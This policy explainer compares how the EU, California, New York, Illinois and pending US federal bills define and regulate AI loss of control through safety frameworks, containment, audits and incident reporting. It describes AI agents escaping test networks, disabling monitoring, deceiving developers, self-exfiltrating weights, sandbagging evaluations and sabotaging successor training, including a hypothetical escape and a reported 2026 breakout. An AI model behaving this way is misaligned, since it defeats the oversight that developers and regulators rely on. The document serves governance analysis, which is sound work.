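# Loss of control in AI law and policy: containment, audit and incident-reporting rules for advanced AI

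## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system, and which rules address it?

In AI law and policy, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the effective control of the company that developed it or the person using it. Since 2023, legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bear on this risk, and a group of US representatives has introduced a federal bill. The laws apply only to the few companies that train the largest general-purpose models. They mostly require a company to write down how it manages severe risks, follow what it has written, and tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong.

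People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct or stop it, or do not find out in time that they should. For instance, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions) might leave the isolated environment in which its developer is testing it, or switch off the monitoring. A poorly chosen goal and broad permissions could be enough to cause this, even if the agent has no wishes of its own. Loss of control differs from misuse, in which the software does what its user wants, as when a chatbot helps someone with a nerve agent. It also differs from ordinary malfunction. If a model misreads a medical record and suggests the wrong dose, the hospital can still correct the error or stop using the model.

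In practice these categories overlap. A thief who copies a model has taken it out of its developer's control, even though the model may obey the thief perfectly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, traces catastrophic risk in its opening findings to "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The findings do not match examples to causes, though the natural reading puts loss of control under malfunctions. That classification is slightly odd, because a system that gets round its monitoring may be working very well.

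### Frontier models, weights and computing power

The laws apply to "frontier" models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) The word "could" matters because many precautions have to come before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper concedes that its definition is too imprecise for regulators to use, and suggests identifying frontier models roughly, by whether they took a very large amount of computation to train.

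Legislators settled on the same substitute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Training adjusts a model's weights, a huge collection of numbers, until its outputs are good enough, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 and under 12 days to reach 10^25, the threshold at which the EU's heavier duties begin.

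Both figures are total numbers of operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, wrongly describes them as operations "per second", which is a measure of a machine's speed that these laws don't use.

The number of models above each threshold is uncertain because outsiders have to estimate training computation. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count above 10^26 is probably too low. It includes no Anthropic models, although CSIS also reports that Anthropic's Mythos, released to a restricted group in April 2026, prompted the White House to consider pre-release government review. Models whose developers disclose little may be missing from the count.

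A compute threshold is practical because a company can work out before training whether the law will apply to it. Its weakness is that computation is only a proxy for danger. Anderljung and colleagues noted that better data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed an earlier Californian bill in 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law aimed only at size could give false comfort.

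The rules provide different ways to change which models they cover. The European AI Office can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, which subjects it to heavier duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, a Department of Commerce official could raise the thresholds by regulation. The official could not lower them, so the bill would be of little help if small models became a concern.

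Anyone who copies a trained model's weights has the model. A copy on someone else's computers runs without the developer's monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. Rules about control therefore often address the security of weights, which protects against both theft and a model transferring its own weights to a machine its developer does not manage.

### Internal use and the four policy tools

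Companies use new models internally before releasing them, to write code or do research. A model with access to its developer's own systems has plenty of opportunity to do harm during this time, so a rule that applied only from public release would miss part of the problem. Under California's SB 53, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes it available to a third party, so the law covers internal use separately. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework (the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks) how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The office receives these summaries and incident reports through a portal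 on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

Losing control of an AI system before its release has become a less theoretical concern. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors announced the bill in July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin cited, in a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

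Governments have four main tools for the problem.

- **Containment duties** concern what a model can reach and do: isolated test environments, restricted permissions, protected weights. SB 53 has a mild version, under which a large developer must describe its practices for securing unreleased weights.
- **Audits** bring in an outside party. The auditor may check whether a company followed its own framework, or may judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which is a much harder question.
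- **Incident reports** tell a public authority that something has gone wrong. Everything depends on which events count, and on how much harm has to happen first.
- **Stop orders** allow a government to suspend or restrict a model. The FRONTIER Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce this power where a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

Most of these tools depend on the safety framework. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all of them call on developers to write a framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks, and take steps to reduce those risks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public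 bodies keep the power to check. This arrangement is flexible and gives governments information they would otherwise lack, but it also lets each company write most of the rules by which others will judge it. CSIS broadly favours the approach, but calls the most widely accepted measures a minimum common denominator.

### From a 2023 paper to the laws of 2025 and 2026

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 listed contributors, from universities and policy institutes as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included evading human control through deception and obfuscation. They wrote in a footnote that it was unclear whether models would develop a tendency to deceive their users, but that it seemed rash to dismiss the possibility.

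Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulation because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go undetected, developers struggle to keep deployed models from causing harm, and models spread quickly, which lets people get around safeguards. They wanted processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. They expected self-regulation to fall short. Much of what they proposed has since become law, particularly risk assessments and reporting, but the licensing of developers has not.

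Governments took up the subject that same year, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, which produced the Bletchley Declaration. CSIS reads the declaration as a commitment by the leading powers to risk-based policies. Most state bills still use the order's compute threshold. According to CSIS, the threshold was also a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, though they chose a lower one.

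The California Legislature then passed a much stronger bill, Senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), for models that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million in computing power, and models that a developer made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut their models down completely, and the bill also placed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. Industry objected loudly, and Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysis recounts that he instead convened a working group of experts to draw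 up a policy framework.

SB 53, also by Wiener, followed that group's report and became law on 29 September 2025. It is a lighter statute than its predecessor and is built on disclosure, but CSIS credits it as the first of the state bills to list loss of control among the risks that developers must manage. New York's legislators added the same risk when they amended the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, reproduced in New York State Senate documents, repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with a new article, so it matters which version of RAISE is quoted.

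Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Another law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argues that the three similar statutes amount to a national standard in practice because frontier developers operate nationwide.

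That standard may not last in its present form. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of this kind, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act would also displace much of the existing state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the targets of the bill's preemption clause.

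### Where the main instruments stand

SB 53 applies from 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. CSIS gives January 2027, but the statute's text supports the earlier date because its 2027 deadlines apply to state agencies, which must publish reports and recommendations, and not to developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) page lists 1 January 2027 as the effective date for the whole article.

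The FRONTIER Act is the least settled of the instruments. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new version would override only less strict state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one in January unless it passes before then.

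The American laws and bills also differ in how they define the largest companies. The states use annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending on AI development over three years, so a laboratory that spends heavily but has little revenue could fall below California's threshold and still count as "large" under the federal bill. Smaller frontier developers have obligations under both approaches. SB 53, for example, requires them to publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents.

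In the table, the date on which the EU's duties began comes from Article 113 of the AI Act.

| Instrument | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main dates | Developers covered | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Enacted June 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025 | Basic duties from 10^23 operations; heavier duties from 10^25, or by designation | CSIS; Article 113 |
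| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models | Voluntary | Final text July 2025 | Companies that sign it; the safety chapter concerns models with systemic risk | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million annual revenue | California Legislature; National Law Review |
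| New York RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in effect | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that someone develops, deploys or operates in New York; upper tier above $500 million annual revenue | New York State Senate; IRMI; CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, not yet in effect | Signed 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Developers of frontier models; most duties above $500 million annual revenue | Davis Wright Tremaine; Greenberg Traurig |
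| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in House committees; sponsor reportedly rewriting it | Introduced 23 July 2026; first frameworks and audits due one year after enactment | Developers of models above 10^26 operations. Over 36 months, "large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending; "very large" means above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | LegiScan; U.S. House of Representatives; Lau and colleagues |

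## How do laws define loss of control?

Statutes in California, New York and Illinois use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it, as does the FRONTIER Act. The surrounding wording limits what the phrase covers, particularly by setting how much harm must follow before a developer has to report. Two other congressional texts define the concept, one so broadly that it would cover a chatbot breaking a minor rule. The EU addresses it through a general definition of systemic risk.

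Safety researchers use the term loosely too. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes concerns that range from a model rapidly copying itself out of its developer's systems to people gradually losing their power over events. The American laws fit the rapid kind much better because they tie catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident, and a gradual loss of power would rarely involve one.

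### Evading control and losing it under SB 53

SB 53 first uses the idea in its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer creates such a risk if its development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model could foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from one incident in which the model does any of the following:

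- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Evading control therefore counts as a catastrophic risk only if deaths, injuries or losses on that scale could follow. The law also excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm involving a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

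The cyberattack and evasion clauses overlap. An agent that broke out of a test and attacked a hospital's network would fit both. The evasion clause matters most for harm that isn't an attack or a recognisable crime, for instance if an agent evaded its restrictions and then crashed a power grid by mistake.

The definitions don't settle how the words "developer or user" apply when someone tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. The model does what its user wants but breaks the limits its developer set. Read literally, the words may mean that it has evaded the developer's control, though most people would call this misuse.

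SB 53 refers to loss of control again in its list of critical safety incidents that developers must report. The list includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights that has the same result. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, a far lower threshold than the 50 people in the definition of catastrophic risk. But property damage alone doesn't count. Suppose an agent escapes and destroys data worth $900 million. Because nobody is physically injured and the loss is under $1 billion, SB 53 probably would not require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

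Deception is the only item on the list that doesn't require actual harm. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that lies only to a customer is therefore excluded. A model that falsely claims to have checked its code may have deceived its developer, but probably not to get around monitoring. Falsifying a log to hide from monitors counts only if it also demonstrates that increased risk, which a single altered entry may or may not do.

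The law also makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour. If engineers test whether a model will disable its monitoring, and it does, they need not report it. Without the exception, companies would have to report the behaviour whenever a test elicited it, which might discourage them from testing. The exception does not cover tests with other purposes, so a company may still have to report a model that falsifies its logs during an ordinary coding exercise.

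### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York's and Illinois's definitions match California's almost word for word. The New York State Senate text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both include the same three routes to catastrophic risk, injury condition on loss of control and deception trigger as California's law. In New York, as in California, a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

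New York's legislature originally passed a wider definition of a "safety incident". According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, the escape or theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. These events counted even if they hurt no one, as long as they gave demonstrable evidence that critical harm had become more likely. When the legislature replaced that text with California's, New York lost a definition that would have covered many near misses.

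The FRONTIER Act would restore some of that breadth at the federal level. In the version that the U.S. House received in July 2026, catastrophic risk still includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. The bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. The larger change is that loss of control and unauthorised access to weights would count as critical safety incidents even without injury. The bill keeps the deception trigger, including the exception for tests designed to elicit deception.

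The bill's entry for loss of control reads only "Loss of control of such model." The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shortens this to "loss of control" and doesn't explain it either. The missing definition matters more in the federal bill than in California's SB 53, under which a company can argue about whether it lost control but usually knows whether anyone died or was injured. Under the federal bill, a company would have only the phrase itself to help it decide whether to report, and it could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day if it failed to report.

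### Two congressional texts that spell it out

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) has the broadest definition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced this bill on 29 September 2025, the day SB 53 became law. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

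- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its human designers or operators have set
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals different from the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity

Only the last of these mentions harm. On a literal reading, a customer-service bot that gives a refund against company policy has produced a loss-of-control scenario, because it has deviated from a rule. A separate definition of "scheming behavior" covers deceiving human designers or operators, for example by hiding true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight. Loss-of-control scenarios and scheming behavior both belong to a wider class of "adverse AI incidents", which also includes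 failed attempts at either.

The senators' definition describes what government testers should look for when they estimate how likely a model is to misbehave. It would be a bad trigger for a reporting duty, since companies would have to report constantly. A company would pay fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in the testing, or for deploying a model without taking part, but not for a loss-of-control scenario itself. The bill doesn't set up a standing system for reporting incidents, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out.

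In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed a more careful definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It covers the potential for AI to substantially reduce people's ability to "oversee, evaluate, monitor, control, contain, restrict access to, disable, or terminate" it. These people must have the authority or responsibility to do these things, and they include developers, users, auditors and government agencies. The system may reduce their ability through deceptive or evasive activity, but this isn't required. The definition expressly covers development, training, testing and evaluation.

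Latta's proposal comes closest of the American texts to explaining what control consists of, but it would impose no safety duties. It is meant to protect companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI risks or agree to hold a model back, so a broad definition of loss of control would let them cooperate in more cases.

### The EU's route through systemic risk

The main legal concept in the EU AI Act is systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market. The effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no threshold for casualties or financial loss and does not mention control. The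 Code of Practice cites both this definition and recital 110 of the Act as legal background. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but create no duties of their own.

Loss of control appears explicitly in the Code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is one of the four risks that companies following the Code must always assess. The copy published by the European Commission (2025) also defines related terms. Deception means behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, such as when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Self-exfiltration means that a model accesses or transfers its own weights, or associated assets, from secure storage.

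These definitions are wider than the American deception trigger. The false belief can be anyone's, the behaviour can occur during a test, and there is no need to show that a catastrophe has become more likely. But the definitions mainly guide what a company assesses in advance. For incident reports, the Code sorts events by their results: serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Loss of control is not a separate category, though the Code lists self-exfiltration as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach.

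### Harm, intent, duration and tests

The table compares the events that each text describes. For the EU it shows the kind of reportable incident closest to loss of control.

| Text and event | Harm required | Must the model deceive or evade anyone? | Do events in tests count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and Illinois SB 315: loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Unclear | Yes, if the harm follows |
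| The same three laws and the FRONTIER Act: deception | None, but the event must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, the developer | Yes, unless the test aimed to elicit deception |
| FRONTIER Act: loss of control | None | Unclear | No exclusion |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: loss-of-control scenario | None, except under the final catch-all | No | Yes, tests are the bill's main purpose |
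| Latta amendment: reduced ability to control | None | No | Yes, expressly |
| EU Code: self-exfiltration of weights | A serious cybersecurity breach | No | Yes, the reporting duty covers a model's whole lifecycle |

The table leaves out duration because none of the American texts mentions it, or whether people could regain control afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, losing an agent for ten minutes is the same kind of event as losing it permanently. This may be sensible for a first report, since a company that has just lost track of an agent doesn't know how long it will be gone, but it makes the definitions much less useful for deciding how seriously to respond.

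SB 53 leaves unclear whether loss of control depends on a model's intent. A model that gains access to another network because an engineer misconfigured its permissions has hardly "evaded" anything, though its developer may well have lost control of it. The law uses "evading" for catastrophic risk and "loss of control" for incidents, so a court could conclude that the two mean different things. The deception trigger seems to require a purpose, because the model must use deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, but the law provides no method for establishing a model's purpose. The Code partly avoids this problem by defining deception by its effect on others' beliefs.

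### One escape under three definitions

In a hypothetical case, a company is testing an agent's hacking skills on an isolated network. The agent finds a flaw in the network's settings, reaches a company server outside the test, and copies a file. An engineer notices and stops it within the hour. Nobody is hurt, and the agent does not try to hide its actions.

Under SB 53 the company has nothing to report. The loss-of-control clause doesn't apply because no death or injury followed, and the agent deceived nobody. Even if the copied file held the model's own weights, the company would have nothing to report, because the clause on weights also has an injury condition. The answer could change only if the agent had used deception, for example by disguising its traffic to get past the monitoring. The company would then have to decide whether a test of hacking skills is an evaluation "designed to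 elicit" such behaviour, and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The New York and Illinois laws would lead to the same results once they take effect.

Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be debatable whether this incident counted as loss of control. The agent acted outside the limits its developer had set, which fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but the company noticed and stopped it within an hour, which looks a lot like control. A cautious lawyer would probably advise reporting it. If the file contained the weights, the question would matter much less, because unauthorised access to weights is reportable by itself.

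The Hawley–Blumenthal definition covers this case most clearly. It was a loss-of-control scenario because the agent operated beyond its intended scope and broke the rules of the test. It would have been an adverse incident even if the agent had tried to get out and failed. The company still wouldn't have to report it, because the bill doesn't require reporting. The case would matter only to the government's testers, as evidence of how the model behaves.

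In Europe, a company that had signed the Code would need to decide whether this was a serious cybersecurity breach. Copying the weights probably would be, but copying a list of test questions probably wouldn't. The Code calls the milder case a near miss, meaning a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

Depending on the text, the same hour leads to no report, probably leads to a report, or falls under no reporting duty at all. The events of 2026 were more complicated than this example, and a later section applies the rules to them.

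### Is the term too vague to enforce?

Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that nobody can enforce rules about loss of control until it is properly defined. She was criticising OpenAI's proposal, published on 2 June 2026, for a federal law based on the state statutes. The proposal names cyber threats, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development as the main risks. Khan observes that the last two have no accepted measurement, so the scheme's main risks include the hardest problems.

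Khan's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress passed CIRCIA, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Khan writes that four years later, it was still not settled which incidents count. She expects a similar dispute over the definition of "critical safety incident", and thinks the outcome will decide whether regulators get reports of real events or "noise or nothing".

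Measuring in advance how likely a model is to escape control is a scientific problem that a statute can't solve. Deciding whether a past incident counts as loss of control is a separate problem, which requires a clear description of the event and much less science. For example, investigators can establish that an agent left its test network without knowing how likely it was to do so.

Khan's criticism therefore does not apply equally to SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 largely avoids the second problem by requiring an injury, which is easy to recognise, but regulators may hear nothing until someone has been hurt. The FRONTIER Act would let them hear earlier, but it is fully exposed to the dispute about what the words mean.

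Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes replacing the single term with degrees. Apollo, which studies how models deceive people and evade safety tests, looked for a common definition in the AI literature and in aviation, nuclear safety and cybersecurity, and didn't find one. Some definitions required that there be no clear path to regaining control, while others included failures that already occur. Its researchers then reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). They ended up with three bands:

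- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering and is difficult to contain, though not impossible.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Apollo wants laws to attach different obligations to each band, so that governments don't overreact to small failures or underprepare for large ones. It argues that the leading policy references don't have to be read as covering every minor deviation. That reading fits SB 53 but is hard to reconcile with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which Apollo names among those references and which explicitly covers minor deviations.

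Persistence is a valuable addition because the American definitions leave it out. The hypothetical escape would be a deviation at most, because the engineer stopped it quickly. But the bands classify events by how they turn out. In the first hour, when a regulator would most want to be notified, nobody knows whether an escaped agent will be a deviation or something much worse. The bands would therefore be more useful for planning and later analysis than as a reporting trigger.

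The playbook partly makes up for this by looking at conditions before anything goes wrong. It recommends that organisations examine where they deploy a system, what it can do there, and what it has permission to do. If these conditions together mean that one malfunction could realistically cause a bounded or strict event, Apollo calls the situation a "state of vulnerability". Intent makes no difference, because an ordinary malfunction could cause the event just as a system with the wrong goals could. Catastrophic risk under SB 53 works similarly, since a developer must deal with the risk before any incident, but the statutory list of incidents includes nothing equivalent to a state of vulnerability.

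The reply to the vagueness criticism is that regulators need broad terms because they are still learning what to look for. A precise list written in 2025 would cover only the failures people had thought of by then. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in the proposal that Khan criticises, which calls for institutions that can update their standards as new evidence arrives. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, argues that testing before release is not enough, and that governments should also collect reports of adverse events so that they can "learn about the technology as it evolves". Ho was defending incident reporting in general, not vague definitions. But regulators can learn only from the events they hear about, and a narrow reporting trigger excludes most of them.

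The state laws have a weak version of this learning process. New York's new AI office must publish a yearly report from January 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do so from January 2029. Both can recommend changes to the law in their reports. But most kinds of incident count only if they involve an injury, so the two agencies may have very little to study.

Khan has a fair answer to the argument about learning. An institution that keeps revising its own standards has wide discretion, and the companies with the most technical knowledge are best placed to influence it. She wants binding rules to change only through public consultation, with reasons given for each change.

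The FRONTIER Act sets out the right procedure for defining loss of control but may not give the regulator the power to do so. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires public notice and comment for every regulation under the bill. It instructs the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security to write criteria for when a developer has substantially modified a model, but gives no similar instruction for loss of control. The Under Secretary might be able to define it indirectly, by setting minimum standards for how companies identify critical safety incidents in their safety frameworks. It would be simpler for Congress to define the term while the sponsors are rewriting the bill. Latta's list of what people must be able to do, from monitoring a system to terminating it, would be a reasonable place to start because it is specific enough to debate and doesn't require anyone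 to have been hurt.

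## Do any rules require developers to contain their models?

No American law requires frontier developers to test their models in isolation or limit what the models can access. The state laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so a containment measure is legally required only if the developer includes it in its framework. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further, because companies that sign it agree not to develop, market or use a model whose systemic risks they have judged unacceptable, although they also write the criteria for that judgement.

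### What goes into a framework

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it "approaches" each of ten subjects. Section 4 of the pending FRONTIER Act, in the July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar list of nine. The table covers the items that matter most for containment. The others concern industry standards, outside assessors, incident response and internal governance.

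| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Identify thresholds and assess each model against them | Where the thresholds lie and which tests to run |
| Mitigations | Apply mitigations in light of the assessments | No separate item | Which safeguards to use, and how strong |
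| Weight security | Secure unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties" | Secure nonpublic weights from unauthorised modification or transfer | The level of security |
| Release | Review the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations when deciding | Review both to determine whether to deploy | Which results would rule out release |
| Internal use | Carry out the same review before extensive internal use; assess and manage the risks, including circumvention of oversight | Review both to determine whether to use the model internally | What restrictions apply inside the company |
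| Changes | Review yearly; publish a justification within 30 days of a material change | The same | Whether to change the framework, and how |

SB 53 does not require a minimum level of safety for any of these subjects, and no agency has to approve the framework. A developer could set its danger thresholds so high that no current model reaches them, describe modest safeguards, and still comply fully.

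The law has more force once a company makes a specific commitment. Suppose its framework says that agents will attempt hacking tasks only on networks with no internet connection. If engineers then run such a test on a connected network, the company has broken its framework and therefore the law. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to use "appropriate" isolation is much harder to break than a promise to disconnect the network.

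Bans on misleading statements offset this slightly. Under SB 53, a large developer may not make materially misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban covers only statements in the transparency reports that accompany new models, and only if the developer knows they are inaccurate or misleading.

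The two texts also differ on protecting model weights. A model that copies its own weights to another machine is not clearly an internal or external "party", so a developer could read SB 53's rule as covering only thieves and disloyal staff. The federal text doesn't mention parties and covers any unauthorised transfer. But it is weaker on mitigations, because it has no item on applying them. Two later items refer to "such mitigation", so the omission looks like a drafting slip.

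The more important difference is that the FRONTIER Act would require a regulator, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary would have to cover every subject on the list and review the requirements at least once a year. They could presumably include isolated testing for certain models, or a minimum standard of weight security. The bill doesn't require the rules to be that specific, though, and a regulation that merely repeated the list would leave companies about as free as they are in California.

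### The EU Code's rule for going ahead

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also starts from a framework that the developer writes. What it adds is a rule about when to stop. The company has to work through several steps for each systemic risk:

1. It defines risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
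2. It describes the safety and security measures that each tier would call for, and justifies its method for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.
3. It tests the model and applies a safety margin. The margin allows for later improvements in the model, for tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and for safeguards that someone or something might get around.
4. It proceeds with development, marketing or use only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

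Signatories can replace the tiers with other criteria for some risks, but not for loss of control. They therefore need a measurable scale for a model's ability to escape control, and Khan's objection about measurement fully applies.

The rules on safeguards are looser. They require safety mitigations to be "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The examples include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, releasing it in stages to vetted users, and defending against its ability to subvert other safeguards, but they do not include isolated test environments.

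The Code requires each company to set a Security Goal that names the attackers its protections are meant to withstand. These attackers must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. An appendix lists protective measures, which a company can phase in as its model becomes more capable. The company may replace a measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. SB 53 doesn't require companies to name the attackers they are protecting against.

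The security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but less sense for loss of control, because a weaker model could still do harm if it escaped with access to valuable systems.

A company that signs the Code could choose generous tiers, but it would have to defend them to a regulator. Signatories must give the European AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. Before marketing a model, they must also send a report that explains in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. In California, a company can redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted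 version for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to send the state a copy.

Signing the Code is one way of demonstrating compliance with the AI Act, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of the company that makes Claude, warns that a powerful model that does much of an AI company's work could interfere with how its successors are trained, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage in the near term to be greatest inside AI companies.

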